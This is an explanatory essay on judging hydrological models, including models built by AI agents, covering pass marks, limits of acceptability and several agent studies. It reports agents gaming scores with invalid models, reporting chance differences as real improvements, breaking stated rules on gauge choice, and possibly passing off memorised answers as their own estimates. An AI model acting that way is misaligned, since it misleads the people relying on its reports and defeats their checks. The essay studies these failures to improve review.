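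Some philosophers think the approach asks too much, since evaluators of climate models often can't tell whether a model is adequate for predicting warming to within a stated margin. Parker replies that evaluators can look for an easier purpose that is still useful. The levee authority, for example, could ask which flood sizes are plausible in 2100 instead of how large the hundred-year flood will be. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses an example from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor way to evaluate data when the people who produce the data are separate from those who use them. The same is probably true of a basin model that someone downloads years later for a use its builder never considered.

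### Why one pass mark fails

Hydrologists often rate a model satisfactory if its NSE is above 0.50, good if it is above 0.65 and very good if it is above 0.75. The model's total flow must also be within 25% of the observed total for a satisfactory rating, and closer for the higher ratings.

An invented river, fed by snowmelt, runs high every June and low every winter. The variance of its daily flow is 100, and the seasonal cycle accounts for 80 of that. A program that uses no weather data and just repeats the average year has an error variance of 20. Its NSE is 1 − 20/100 = 0.80, which is very good, and its total flow is exactly right. But it predicts the same flow on 1 June every year, so it could never warn of an unusual flood.

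A fairer test replaces the lazy rival in the NSE, which always predicts the mean, with one that repeats the average year:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q^{\mathrm{sim}}_t - Q^{\mathrm{obs}}_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q^{\mathrm{season}}_t - Q^{\mathrm{obs}}_t)^2}$$

On this river, a model with an NSE of 0.85 scores 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. A model with an NSE of 0.75, rated good on the usual scale, scores −0.25, so it is less accurate than the calendar benchmark. On a desert river with no seasonal pattern, a model with an NSE of 0.45 would fail on the usual scale but might still give useful flood warnings.

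The pass mark also depends on the quantity being modelled. *Establishing performance criteria for evaluating watershed-scale sediment and nutrient models* recommends a daily NSE above 0.45 for sediment, 0.30 for total nutrients and 0.35 for dissolved nutrients. These marks reflect what published models tend to achieve, so they are lower for quantities that are harder to model. They are useful for comparing a new model with existing ones, but a farmer or a regulator may need a model that performs much better than usual. Harmel et al. (2014) note that legal and regulatory uses may demand a high standard, while a lower one is probably acceptable for exploratory work.

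*When Does AI for PDEs Yield Scientific Evidence?* (2026), a paper on AI models for the equations of physics, describes the general mismatch between a model's score and how well its output supports a claim. The score depends on the output and on a reference or a tested constraint. Support for the claim also depends on what the claim is, the assumptions behind it and the standard of evidence. The score doesn't settle the claim without an argument connecting the two, and the method that scores best can differ from the one that best supports the claim.

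### Setting the limits before the run

Beven and Lane want modellers to focus on rejecting models. They start from Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a human questioner tries to tell a computer from a person. Others had adapted this test to environmental models, which pass if experts can't distinguish their output from observations. Beven and Lane propose a more demanding and specific test, in which the output must convince relevant experts that the model is acceptable for a particular purpose, given the errors in the data.

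In practice, they use limits of acceptability, which Beven had already proposed for GLUE. Before running the model, the modeller works out how far errors in the observations could put them from a correct simulation. Any run outside those limits fails.

Beven and Lane give eight principles for these tests:

1. The people with a stake in the project agree what the model must do before anyone tests it.
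2. Nobody should expect a model to perform better than the data that drive and test it, so the modeller examines those data first.
3. A model that contradicts secure evidence about the system isn't fit for purpose.
4. The aim is to get the right results for the right reasons, as well as to reach a decision.
5. The criteria must allow every model to fail.
6. A pass is always conditional, because the future may bring surprises.
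7. Someone should evaluate the evaluators.
8. The modeller keeps an audit trail of the criteria, the expected errors and the steps taken to gain trust in the model.

The fifth and seventh principles respond to modelers' habit of rejecting few models. In one comparison that Beven and Lane describe, 21 land surface models gave highly variable results for a large basin in northern Scandinavia. The study's 26 authors rejected one model because its water balance was off by more than 3 mm a year, and kept the other 20. Experts who have spent their careers on a type of model may be reluctant to find it unfit.

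Experts need not all be modellers. In the English town of Pickering, scientists developed a flood model together with people whose homes had flooded. *On (in)validating environmental models. 2. Implementation of a Turing-like Test* (Beven, Lane and colleagues, 2022) reports that this work challenged official assumptions about how much protection the town wanted and whether storing water on the floodplain could help. The town ended up with a different flood strategy.

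### 100,000 runs on the River Kent

Beven and colleagues applied limits of acceptability to a model of the River Kent in Cumbria, England, which drains 209 square kilometres of upland. The model, Dynamic Topmodel, is process-based, and they used it to predict how measures such as tree planting and floodplain storage would change flood peaks.

They derived the limits from runoff coefficients. A storm's runoff coefficient $C$ is its runoff divided by its rain. For the suspect storm in the levee basin, with 20 mm of recorded rain and 24 mm of runoff, it is 1.2. For each storm, the researchers found past storms with similar rain, peak flow and initial wetness, and took the range of their coefficients, from $C_{\text{low}}$ to $C_{\text{high}}$. They used these to scale the recorded flow:

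$$Q_{\text{low}} = Q_{\text{obs}}\,\frac{C_{\text{low}}}{C}, \qquad Q_{\text{high}} = Q_{\text{obs}}\,\frac{C_{\text{high}}}{C}$$

Suppose the recorded peak of the levee storm is 6 cubic metres per second and similar storms have coefficients from 0.6 to 1.0. The limits are then 3 and 5, so a model that matched the recorded peak exactly would fail. That makes sense if the record is probably wrong, and it avoids penalising a model for conserving water. The researchers also allowed the timing to be off by up to two hours either way.

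They ran the model with 100,000 random parameter sets over a period that included Storm Desmond, which in December 2015 produced the river's highest flow on record.

| What the run had to keep inside the limits | Runs that passed |
|---|---|
| Every 15-minute time step | 0 |
| 99% of time steps | 0 |
| 95% of time steps | 1 |
| 90% of time steps | 498 |
| All 40 of the highest flood peaks | 0 |
| The 26 highest flood peaks | 3,249 |

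Some of the rejected runs had an NSE above 0.9. Allowing a few failures, as statisticians often do, is risky here because the failures can occur during floods. Some of the 498 runs greatly overpredicted the highest peaks. The 3,249 runs that passed on the 26 highest peaks did not include the runs with the best NSE, so a modeller who picked the run with the top score would have chosen one that failed on at least one of those peaks.

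The researchers then tried the 3,249 on two other periods with damaging floods. In 2005, 118 passed on all of the 11 highest peaks, but none passed on all of the 12 highest. In 2009, 1,074 passed on the 15 highest, but none on the 16 highest. In a later analysis, *UPH Problem 20*, Beven, Page and colleagues (2024) ranked every time step by flow and allowed up to 5% of the steps above any given flow to fall outside the limits. Under this rule, 2,064 runs passed for flows down to 10 cubic metres per second, compared with Desmond's peak of 527.

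Different model runs can match the peaks at one gauge equally well, a problem called equifinality. The researchers fed some of the runs that passed this check into a second model, which simulates how water spreads over land, and two of them led to predictions of flooding in different places north of the town of Kendal. A map of the flood could eliminate one of the two, along with the runs that resembled it. This was only a demonstration, because the researchers' map came from a third model, but a satellite image or a few cheap level sensors would make it a real test.

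### Can a modeller just loosen the limits?

The choice of 26 peaks is questionable. The researchers fixed the width of the limits before the runs, but they apparently chose how many peaks a run had to match only after every run had failed, and the share of runs that pass drops sharply at the 27th peak. They acknowledge that accepting the model on this basis is a subjective decision.

Every pass mark is someone's choice, including an NSE of 0.50, which nobody derived from the Kent or from flood management. The width of the limits, however, comes from rain and river data, so a modeller can't widen them to rescue a poor model without changing a separate analysis that others can inspect. The modeller can still choose which observations count. The audit trail records that choice, and testing on the other periods shows how useful the looser criterion is. In the Kent study, the researchers could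 no longer claim that the model reproduces the river, only that certain runs reproduce its largest floods. That may be enough for studying flood peaks, but not for planning for drought. If the researchers had reported only the 26 peaks, readers would have seen the model pass without learning that it had failed on other observations.

Limits can also be too generous. About 84% of the random parameter sets passed on Storm Desmond, the flood of most interest, possibly because nearly all the rain runs off in a storm that size whatever the parameters. The test is therefore weakest at telling good parameter sets from bad ones in the kind of flood a levee designer would care about most. The runoff method also works only on rivers that respond quickly to rain, because the modeller has to separate the runoff of one storm from that of the next.

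### What happens when an agent sets the standard

In most studies of AI-built models, people have chosen the test period, the score and the pass mark. Fang and colleagues left all three to the agent. They gave Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, four open questions along with the data:

- How can a neural network that keeps account of water, called SWAN, do better in basins it wasn't trained on?
- How should a model use the water released from a reservoir to predict flow below the dam?
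- How do the number and mix of training basins affect an LSTM?
- Should a model take recent flow observations as an input, or use them to correct its internal state?

The agent studied each question under three harnesses, for 12 experiments in total. The first harness was Codex as supplied. The second added the tools of HydroMind, the researchers' own software, which offers 84 ready-made models and stores the settings, trained model and predictions of every run. The third also added a written research procedure that required the agent to write a research design before running any model, work in rounds, and record each change to the design and the reason for it.

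The experiments produced 84 claims that one model or method was better than, worse than or similar to another. The researchers recomputed each difference from the agent's predictions and read the code to see whether it made the comparison the claim described. A claim held only if it passed both checks.

| | Codex alone | With tools | With tools and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 23 | 20 | 41 |
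| Claims that did not hold | 7 (30%) | 4 (20%) | 2 (5%) |
| Claims with the agent's own test, interval or decision rule* | 48% | 53% | 83% |
| Experiments with acceptance criteria written before the final results | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

*Leaving out claims about computing time only.

All 13 failed claims reported a difference that could have been random variation. In one, the agent claimed that a new model had cut the average error by 0.033 mm per hour, which was within the statistical uncertainty. Only one of the 13 also had code that compared the wrong things. The tools made every result traceable but did little to stop the agent from reporting random variation as an improvement.

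When it followed the procedure, the agent set its criteria in advance. For the question about recent flow observations, it required a median NSE difference of at least 0.01, statistical significance, agreement on a second score and no serious increase in missed flood peaks. In the SWAN experiment, it discarded an apparent improvement after finding that the training and validation years overlapped, and recorded the reason.

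The criteria seem to help only with what they cover. For the reservoir question, the agent's criterion was that the model's water should balance very precisely. It set no minimum size for an improvement in predicted flow. Both failed claims under the third harness came from this experiment.

The headline figures probably overstate the effect. Ten of the 13 failures came from the reservoir question, and the other three from the question about recent flow. The reservoir question covered a single 114-square-kilometre area, where chance differences are harder to rule out than across hundreds of basins. Reservoir claims made up 9 of the 23 claims under Codex alone but only 5 of the 41 under the full procedure. If each harness had produced the same mix of reservoir and other claims, the failure rates would have been about 20%, 21% and 9%. The tools would then no longer appear to help, but the full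 procedure would still cut the failure rate by more than half.

Fang and colleagues also ran each question only once under each harness, with one language model, so the variation between runs is unknown. They tested their own software and did the rechecking themselves, so they have a stake in the result, although their commercial interest is small because licences are free on request or cost 0.99 yuan. Evidence from outside hydrology is mixed. They cite Xia and Wang, who found that a procedure accepting only claims with recorded evidence cut unsupported claims from about 13% to 5%, but also Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that the language model explained far more of an agent's behaviour than the harness did.

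In this study, a claim holds if the agent's own materials support it, which is a weaker test than whether it is true of rivers. Nobody told the agent what decision the models were for. Its threshold of 0.01 in NSE is a reasonable guard against noise, but it is unrelated to whether a forecaster would issue a better warning. The procedure gets an agent to commit to a standard, but the people who will use the model still have to decide what that standard should be.

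### When the score rewards the wrong models

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the agent mistook chance gains for real improvement. Agents can also raise a score without doing the task, and which models count as successes then depends on the choice of evaluation. Ma, Venetoulias and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond a Better Score*, using recordings from a dark matter detector. People had injected known signals into the detector, so ground truth existed. Each agent had a nominal 24 hours to build models that recovered the signals from the noise, and a perfect recovery would score 10.1.

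Ma and colleagues counted a model as valid if it passed automatic checks, such as one for nearly constant output, and then a review of its code, records and behaviour. A language model did this review using a written rubric, and domain experts reviewed its judgements. The agents building the models could see the automatic checks but not the rubric. The researchers' own system, SIDERIUS, divides the work among specialised agents, each with a fixed specification of its inputs and outputs.

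| System | Models proposed | Valid models | Best score, any model | Best score, valid models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 272 | 7 (2.6%) | 14.4 | −0.7 |
| Codex | 488 | 8 (1.6%) | 14.7 | −0.6 |
| SIDERIUS, fixed sequence of steps | 36 | 13 (36.1%) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, with a data-analysis agent | 33 | 16 (48.5%) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| SIDERIUS, language model chooses the steps | 47 | 30 (63.8%) | 2.8 | 2.7 |
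| The same, with a data-analysis agent | 180 | 4 (2.2%) | 6.2 | −0.3 |

Codex ranks first on score alone, but its score is better than perfect, which is a sign that something is wrong. Once the review removes the invalid models, Codex's score falls below zero and SIDERIUS ranks first, although both used the same language model. The automatic checks would not have changed the ranking much, because 616 of the 733 models that failed the review had passed those checks.

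Adding an agent that analyses the data cut the valid share from 63.8% to 2.2% (last row of the table), which complicates the case for a more elaborate harness. Ma and colleagues suspect that the extra information helped the system find more ways to raise the score, but they haven't tested this. They ran each set-up once and refined the rubric on the same models it then judged, so the rubric may do worse on new models. The failure rates come from one detector and one unusually exploitable score, so it would be a mistake to expect the same rates in river models.

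Frochte and Schmidt's agents did better when the task stated the error threshold, but Ma and colleagues' agents could see the automatic checks and still produced hundreds of invalid models that passed them. So the levee authority would probably do best to write its purpose and its limits of acceptability into the task, and to keep some of the flood record and part of the review where the agent can't reach them.

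## What new errors appear when an AI builds the model?

To decide which part of a review to keep out of an agent's reach, the levee authority needs to know which mistakes to look for. Hydrologists made most of them long before agents existed. They confused units, averaged over the wrong area and stopped calibration too early. Even the agent's motor model created energy because of an ordinary mistake, fitting one physical constant as if it were two. An agent makes such mistakes faster, and in more models than anyone has time to read.

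Other errors are new in kind because they come from how language models work. An agent can repair a program until it runs without anyone having thought about what it calculates. It can follow a written rule on one run and break it on the next, and it may have learned the answers to the test from published papers. Careless human work often comes with messy code and a vague report, which can alert reviewers, but an agent usually writes tidy code and a fluent report whether or not the science is right. Some of the hallucinations in legoESM's code, for example, were subtle.

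### Code that runs and gives the wrong answer

In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* (April 2026), Zhou, Qian and Leung of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory measured how often language models produce silent failures, runs that finish normally with plausible but wrong output. They gave six language models seven tasks analysing output from E3SM, the US Department of Energy's Earth system model. The easiest task took three steps and summarised the flow records of six rivers. The hardest took 23 steps and compared simulated rain, evaporation and runoff with observations in six basins. These tasks analyse a model rather than build one, but building one involves the same unit conversions and area averages.

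Each language model did each task four times by writing a Python script from scratch and four times using the researchers' software, ESFlow. With ESFlow, it chose from 24 tools written by people and specified how the output of one fed into the next. If a run crashed, the researchers sent the error message back to the language model and let it try again, up to three times.

| Outcome of 168 runs | Own code, first attempt | Own code, after debugging | Tools, first attempt | Tools, after debugging |
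|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9 (5%) | 15 (9%) | 137 (82%) | 143 (85%) |
| Silent failure | 27 (16%) | 66 (39%) | 8 (5%) | 8 (5%) |
| Obviously wrong | 21 (13%) | 37 (22%) | 0 | 3 (2%) |
| Crashed | 111 (66%) | 50 (30%) | 23 (14%) | 14 (8%) |

A silent failure can be hard to see, as in a script GPT-5 wrote to work out the water balance of six basins. The script drew a polished figure with averages within 1–2% of the correct ones, but it counted coastal grid cells as if they were all land. Suppose a basin covers 50 equal cells, half of one cell is sea, and the land produces 2 mm of runoff a day. Only 49.5 cells are land, so the runoff from all cells adds up to 99. Dividing by 49.5 gives the correct average of 2 mm, but dividing by 50 gives 1.98 mm, which is 1% too low.

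A water balance check would not catch this mistake, because it shrinks rain, evaporation and runoff by the same 1% and they still add up. But if someone combined the program's evaporation and runoff with rain data from another source, 8 mm of the levee basin's 800 mm of yearly rain would seem to be missing, and a modeller could easily take it for deep leakage. A reviewer can find the mistake by testing the program on a case with a known answer, such as 1 mm of runoff everywhere on land and none at sea. The average over land should be exactly 1 mm, but this program would return 0.99 mm.

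Leaving out the land fraction is an old mistake, but the effect of debugging is closer to a new one. Of the 111 scripts that crashed, 61 ran to completion after the language model tried to repair them. Only 6 of those were correct, while 39 were silent failures and 16 were obviously wrong. An error message can show that two tables have different shapes, but a missing land fraction produces no message. The repair loop therefore removes the mistakes that a reviewer would have noticed and leaves the rest. Human programmers also fix whatever crashes first, but they usually check the numbers afterwards, and this loop included no such check.

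A reviewer wants to know how likely a plausible result is to be right. Among the scripts that either gave a correct answer or failed silently, 9 of 36 (25%) were correct on the first attempt and 15 of 81 (19%) were correct after debugging. With the tools, 143 of 151 (95%) were correct after debugging. The three most capable language models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced 26 of the 39 new silent failures that appeared during debugging, mainly because they were better at getting a broken script to run.

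There were still 8 silent failures with the tools, all from o4-mini, a smaller model. In most of them, the task asked for 1985–1989 and o4-mini entered only 1985 and 1989, so the tool ran correctly on the wrong data. A person can find this mistake by reading the workflow, which is typically about 15 lines long in ESFlow, compared with 100 to 300 for an equivalent script.

### How harsh was the test?

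Zhou and colleagues counted a run as correct only if its numbers matched their own reference bit for bit. This rule is very strict, because two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can differ in the last digit, and an analyst can sometimes choose between two defensible methods. In September 2026 an anonymous referee of *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?* asked whether the researchers had checked each silent failure individually to separate real errors from rounding differences and equally valid methods.

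The rule also favours the tools. Calls to the same tool with the same settings produce bit-identical output, whereas a script written from scratch has to reproduce that output independently. The referee pointed out that if the reference came from the same tools, a mistake inside a tool would appear in both the reference and the agent's output, and would count as a success. The referee also asked whether the scripts could have called the tools. If they couldn't, the test can't separate the benefit of having tested code from the benefit of restricting the agent.

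The main result holds despite most of these problems. Even if every silent failure was a correct answer, the scripts would have succeeded in 21% of first attempts and 48% after debugging, still far below 82% and 85%. Two-thirds of the scripts crashed, which has nothing to do with whether answers matched to the last digit. The researchers also traced 24 of the 27 first-attempt silent failures to units, averaging or the choice of method. A few of their examples are arguable, such as a simpler way of moving data between grids, but most are plain errors. In one, a script dropped every cell with negative runoff before averaging, which raised the result.

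So 39% is probably somewhat too high as a rate of scientific error, though the rise during debugging looks real. The figure may not describe today's agents well, because the language models date from April 2026 or earlier, each wrote its script in one go, and nobody told them to test their output against simple cases. An agent that can run its own code and has been given such tests would probably do better.

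### Calibration without judgement

Each calibration run has a score, so calibration is easy to check in one sense, but someone still has to judge which parameter to change and when to stop. The team that built HydroAgent tested nine language models on these judgments in May 2026, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Each agent calibrated CREST, the US flood model, for four river gauges. It could adjust the parameters and rerun the simulation up to 20 times per gauge, and after each run it received the NSE and measures such as the error in the flood peak.

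Several agents stopped very early, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro running only one round and GPT-5.4 Pro two. On the main test gauge, the three best models used 17.7 rounds on average and the other six used 5.5. The agents' best scores ranged from −0.16 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while a human expert scored 0.85. Automatic diagnosis was also unreliable. It labeled one run well calibrated with an NSE of 0.22, although hydrologists usually want at least 0.50.

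The paper is inconsistent about what these scores are. The abstract presents them as results across the four gauges, and the conclusion calls 0.65 to 0.75 the best models' mean over the four. The detailed results suggest that they come only from the main gauge, whose basin covers 329 square kilometres. According to an appendix, no model did better than "satisfactory" on the largest basin, which covers 40,792 square kilometres. If the best score there was at most 0.65, the other three gauges would have to average at least 0.78 to give a mean of 0.75, but the researchers put the ceiling at about 0.75. They also write that Claude Opus 4.7 outdid the human expert on the largest basin, which is hard to reconcile with the appendix.

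Another reason not to read 0.75 as forecasting skill is that each agent apparently saw its score on the same two months of flow that produced its final result. The researchers call the four gauges held out because they did not use them to train their own model. For the agents, the 0.75 is a measure of fit, and it would probably be lower on other months.

Even the best AI models sometimes diagnosed a problem correctly and then changed the wrong thing. For example, an agent would write that the simulated river receded incorrectly after a flood, and would then adjust how fast water moves down the channel, even though the recession depends mostly on how the soil stores and releases water. The diagnosis in the log reads like an expert's, but a reviewer can test the fix by rerunning the model with only that parameter changed and checking whether the error shrinks.

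The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 2,576 fragments of earlier calibration runs. They call these expert examples, but they came from GPT-5 runs filtered by score. The trained model learned the vocabulary and format of those runs, but it ran only one to four simulations per gauge, down from 13 to 16 before training, and its NSE on the main gauge fell from 0.65 to −17.53. After further training that rewarded better simulations, the model made repeated attempts again and its score rose to 0.68. On the largest basin, the final version still scored −0.84.

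An AI agent may stop calibrating too early. A tired hydrologist does this too, but usually knows the job is unfinished. A reviewer can't tell from the final parameters and the NSE alone whether the agent stopped early, so the useful evidence is the full log of rounds, including how many the agent left unused. Running a conventional optimisation routine on the same data also shows how much better the fit could have been.

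These results are already dated. *Agentic AI in Hydrologic Modeling* (Li, 2026), a conference talk by the HydroAgent paper's lead author, adds GPT-5.5 Pro to the models tested, but its abstract gives no scores. *Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Autonomous Calibration of Urban Drainage Models* (Teuber, 2026) is more encouraging. In its case study, a group of agents calibrated a drainage model about as well as an automatic routine. This suggests that early stopping is a fault of particular models and instructions, although drainage pipes are a more controlled system than a river basin, and matching an optimiser is a weaker result than matching an expert.

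### The right equations in the wrong place

A model can have sound equations and fit the data well but still represent the wrong river. AQUAH, the agent that turns a one-sentence request into a flood simulation, has to choose a gauge to represent the basin's outlet. In the prompt, Yan and colleagues excluded any gauge on or below a reservoir and instructed the agent to recheck its choice against that rule before answering. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten times each on three basins.

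In the simplest basin, nearly every run chose the right gauge. In a second basin, which had competing tributaries, Claude was right nine times out of ten, GPT-4o six times and Gemini never. In the third, one gauge was immediately below a dam, and most runs chose it despite the rules. GPT-4o avoided it most often, in four runs out of ten.

In the levee basin, a 30 mm storm falls when the soil holds 90 mm of water and has a true capacity of 100 mm. After 3 mm evaporates, 17 mm runs off, but a dam above the gauge holds back 10 mm, so the gauge records 7 mm. Calibrating a model that omits the dam will then give a soil capacity of 110 mm, since 90 + 30 − 3 − 110 is also 7. For a 60 mm storm with the same starting soil moisture and evaporation, the model predicts 37 mm of runoff. If the reservoir is already full, 47 mm comes down the river.

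A person could also pick that gauge by accident. Unusually, the agent was given the rule but broke it in some runs and not others. A reviewer would see a gauge number with a short justification and a simulation that might fit well. Neither the NSE nor a water balance check on the program would reveal the dam. A map of reservoirs would, and Yan and colleagues suggest adding one. A program could also apply the rule before the language model receives the list of gauges, which is much safer than relying on the model to follow it. Newer language models may choose better than the 2025 models used in the tests. However, two months after the paper reported the problem, HyDROS (2025), the University of Oklahoma laboratory that announced AQUAH, promoted the component as one that "finds the right hydrologic outlet".

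The choice of model structure can vary in the same way. Schultze, Eythorsson and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Understand Hydrology?*, asked a language model to recommend the components of a river model from a fixed menu. The recommended models ran but were often not the best-performing ones, and identical prompts produced different recommendations. A reviewer who sees one recommendation with its reasons cannot tell that another run might have given a different one. Repeating the request ten times takes little effort. If the answers differ, the authority has several candidate models and should compare their predictions, as modellers do with parameter sets in GLUE.

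An early choice can also spoil a forecast even when all the later calculations are correct. *Community HydroAgent* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a flood-forecasting agent in which the language model does not do the arithmetic. The system first sorts past floods into types by size, and an ordinary optimiser calibrates a process-based model for each type. When a new flood approaches, the language model compares it with similar past floods and estimates a range for its peak and total volume. Fixed rules then use that estimate to choose the parameters. The agent pauses for an expert's approval after each of the first three steps.

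The language model's judgement improved the forecasts on Oregon's South Yamhill River. The median Kling-Gupta efficiency was between 0.72 and 0.75, depending on the language model, and fell to 0.66 without that judgement. But for one type of flood, which gives weak early signals, the language model misjudged the coming flood, so the rules chose the wrong parameters and the forecast got worse. The expert who approves the final forecast sees a smooth curve from a properly calibrated model, so this error is best caught at the first pause. Also running the forecast with the parameters for neighbouring flood types would show how much it depends on the language model's judgement.

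### Reports that agree with themselves

Reviewers often check whether a report's conclusions match its tables, but *SCIRIGOR* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, September 2026) suggests this is nearly useless for an agent's work. The paper presents a test of 100 questions from 27 scientific articles, with the original data and code. An agent had to analyse the data and produce a program, numerical results, a figure and a list of claims. The researchers then checked separately whether the agent had used the right data, whether the numbers followed from the data, and whether the figure and claims followed from the numbers.

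Across 11 combinations of language model and settings, an agent's claims agreed with its results 91.8% of the time when the results were right and 91.0% of the time when they were wrong. About 51% of the runs that executed had correct results, so a reviewer who picks one at random has a 51% chance of getting one with correct numbers. Confirming that the claims match the numbers leaves that chance at 51%, while checking the figure against the numbers raises it to about 55%.

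The best system got the whole chain right in 18% of cases. That standard is demanding, since one missing finding or badly drawn figure is enough to fail, and the researchers' list of acceptable alternative methods may be incomplete. The cases come mostly from economics, computing and social science, with only seven from the physical sciences and none about building a river model, so the rates probably don't carry over to hydrology. The reason for the high agreement should still apply, which is that an agent writes its claims from its own numbers and usually copies them faithfully.

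The reverse can happen too. One case in the test asks how extreme heat affects the workload of food-delivery riders. The statistical model stores its estimate and both ends of its uncertainty range as logarithms, and all three need the conversion

$$100\,(e^{x} - 1)$$

to become percentages. An estimate of 0.166 becomes an 18% increase. Liu and colleagues describe how an agent could convert the estimate and forget the range, yet still write the correct sentence, with 18.0% and a range of 12.6% to 23.6%. The stored range would be 0.12 to 0.21, and the figure would plot it that way. A reviewer who compared the sentence with the published article would find no fault.

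Of the runs that failed, 48% first went wrong when the agent selected or transformed the data, and another 30% crashed or left out a required file. Fewer than one in ten first went wrong in the figure, the claims or the record of sources. A hydrologist with one afternoon to review an agent's model should therefore start by checking which gauges, years and units the agent used, and read the discussion last. Fang and colleagues' agent produced mostly sound numbers but reported chance differences as improvements. Agents also sometimes raise their score without doing the task.

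Fluent writing makes these errors harder to see. Yan and colleagues had hydrologists and a language model grade AQUAH's reports out of ten, then averaged the two scores. All five language models they compared scored higher for clarity than for the simulation results. Claude Opus 4, the best overall, got 7.95 for clarity and 5.60 for results. AQUAH is also instructed to discuss the warm-up period in its report if the simulated flow is more than 90% too low. The warm-up period is the early part of a run, before the soil moisture settles. It is a real cause of error, but the instruction gives the agent this explanation even when the cause is something else.

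Agents may also do less checking than the word "validated" suggests. *HydroScholar AI* describes an agent that takes a hydrological study from the first question to a draft paper. In its case study, an expert still had to choose the methods, including validation beyond checking for missing values.

### When the builder already knows the answer

Suppose the levee authority withholds the flow record for 2011–2020 and asks an agent for a model of the basin. A 2021 doctoral thesis calibrated the same bucket model on all the data from 1990 to 2020 and published the parameters. If the agent's language model was trained on that thesis, the agent may start with those parameters and will then do well on the withheld years, because the parameters were fitted partly to the floods in those years. This is called contamination.

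A hydrologist who had read the thesis could say so and start again. A language model can't reliably list what it learned from, and the agent may present the parameters as its own estimate. To a reviewer, contamination looks like an unusually good result in a well-studied basin. An agent with internet access can cause the same problem more simply by downloading the withheld record from the agency that runs the gauge.

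There is little direct evidence of how much AI agents gain on a test from having memorised or retrieved the answers. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) treats this as a serious risk to its own test of AI agents. Its designers keep adding new questions and supply software that blocks access to the answers, but these precautions don't measure the gain. There appears to be no published measurement of it for a river basin.

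The tests described above don't rule out that the language models remembered the river flows. HydroAgent was tested on public US gauges for periods in 2018 and 2019, so the flow records were online before the language models were trained. Memory probably made little difference there, because remembering a river's flow doesn't show an agent which CREST parameters will reproduce it, and most of the scores were poor. The risk is greater when the language model estimates a flood's size directly, as in the system of Yang and colleagues. If the prompt identifies the river and the date, a good estimate of a past flood could come from memory instead of judgement.

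The cleanest check is to score the model on floods that happened after the language model's training ended and that the agent couldn't look up. The authority may have to wait years for a large flood. Meanwhile, it can disguise the basin by removing names and gauge numbers and shifting the dates by a whole number of years, then run the agent again. If the score stays the same, memory probably wasn't helping. If it falls, the cause could be contamination or the loss of legitimate knowledge, such as the region's soils and climate. The authority can separate the two by telling the agent about the soils and climate while still hiding the name.

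## Does agreement between AI-built models count as evidence?

Disguising the basin can expose a model that scored well from memory, but the levee authority learns nothing from it about the floods of 2100. When environmental modellers lack ground truth, they often compare many models. Climate centres, for example, run the same scenarios through their own models, and people tend to trust the results that most of the models agree on. Agents make such comparisons easy, so the authority could commission a hundred models of its basin. If nearly all of them predicted a flood peak close to 500 cubic metres per second, the authority would still need to know how likely the models were to share a mistake.

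### Why a hundred models can be worth fewer than two

Suppose each model's predicted peak has a typical error of 50 cubic metres per second. Write $s$ for that typical error, so that the error variance is $s^2$, and $r$ for the correlation between the errors of any two models. If $r$ is 0 the errors are unrelated, and if it is 1 every model makes the same error. The variance of the average of $n$ models comes from adding up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$, and dividing by $n^2$:

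$$\frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\,r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

If the models' errors are unrelated, averaging a hundred models leaves 1% of the variance and cuts the typical error from 50 to 5. If the errors have a correlation of $r = 0.6$, averaging a hundred models leaves 60.4% of the variance and a typical error of 39. Ten such models would leave 64%, so the other ninety make little difference. The variance can never fall below $rs^2$, where $s^2$ is the error variance of a single model, so even an unlimited number of these models would reduce it only as much as 1/0.6, or about 1.7, independent models.

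The formula makes more sense if we split each model's error into a part shared by all the models, with variance $rs^2$, and a part of its own, with variance $(1-r)s^2$. Averaging removes only the models' own parts, and the spread among the models comes only from those parts.

| Error correlation | Typical spread among the models (m³/s) | Typical error of the mean of 100 models (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
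| 0 | 50 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 32 | 39 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 47 |

As the correlation between the models' errors rises, the models agree more closely but their average becomes less accurate. A reviewer who saw a spread of 16 and assumed independent errors would estimate the typical error of the average at 1.6, which is one-thirtieth of its actual size.

Nobody can work out $r$ from the predictions alone. A spread of 16 could come from accurate, independent models with a typical error of 16, or from poor models with a typical error of 50 and an $r$ of 0.9. The formula also assumes that errors average zero. If every model predicts too low because they all use the same faulty rain record, that bias adds to the error the formula gives.

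### Ten predictions for Chicken Creek

Models built by people share errors too, and one experiment shows how. In 2005 a mining company built Chicken Creek, a 6-hectare artificial catchment in north-eastern Germany. It has 2 to 3 metres of sand on a layer of clay that lets almost no water through, so its boundaries are much better known than those of a natural basin. *Comparative predictions of discharge from an artificial catchment (Chicken Creek)* (Holländer, Blume and colleagues, 2009) describes how ten groups predicted its water flows, each with a different model. The groups received the shape of the ground, the soil texture, the weather, the initial groundwater levels and an aerial photograph, but no flow data.

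For the second year, the predicted flow ranged from 19 to 346 mm, while the flow calculated from measurements at the outlet was 105 mm. Eight of the ten groups predicted too much flow. Using the midpoint for the one group that gave a range, the average prediction was about 199 mm and the standard deviation about 110 mm. If the errors had been independent, the average should have been off by about 110/√10, or 35 mm, but it was off by 94 mm. One year in one catchment is too little data to determine $r$, but we would expect this pattern from shared errors.

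The researchers traced much of the spread to the modellers' personal judgement. Every group had to estimate from soil texture how fast water moves through the sand, and the estimates ranged from about 50 to 417 mm per hour. One modeller borrowed values from Swedish sands. Another group's model first sent 70% of the rain to the outlet, which the group thought was too much given what they knew of dry German and Austrian catchments. They deepened the layer from which water evaporates, which cut the share to about 50%, but the real share that year was 19%.

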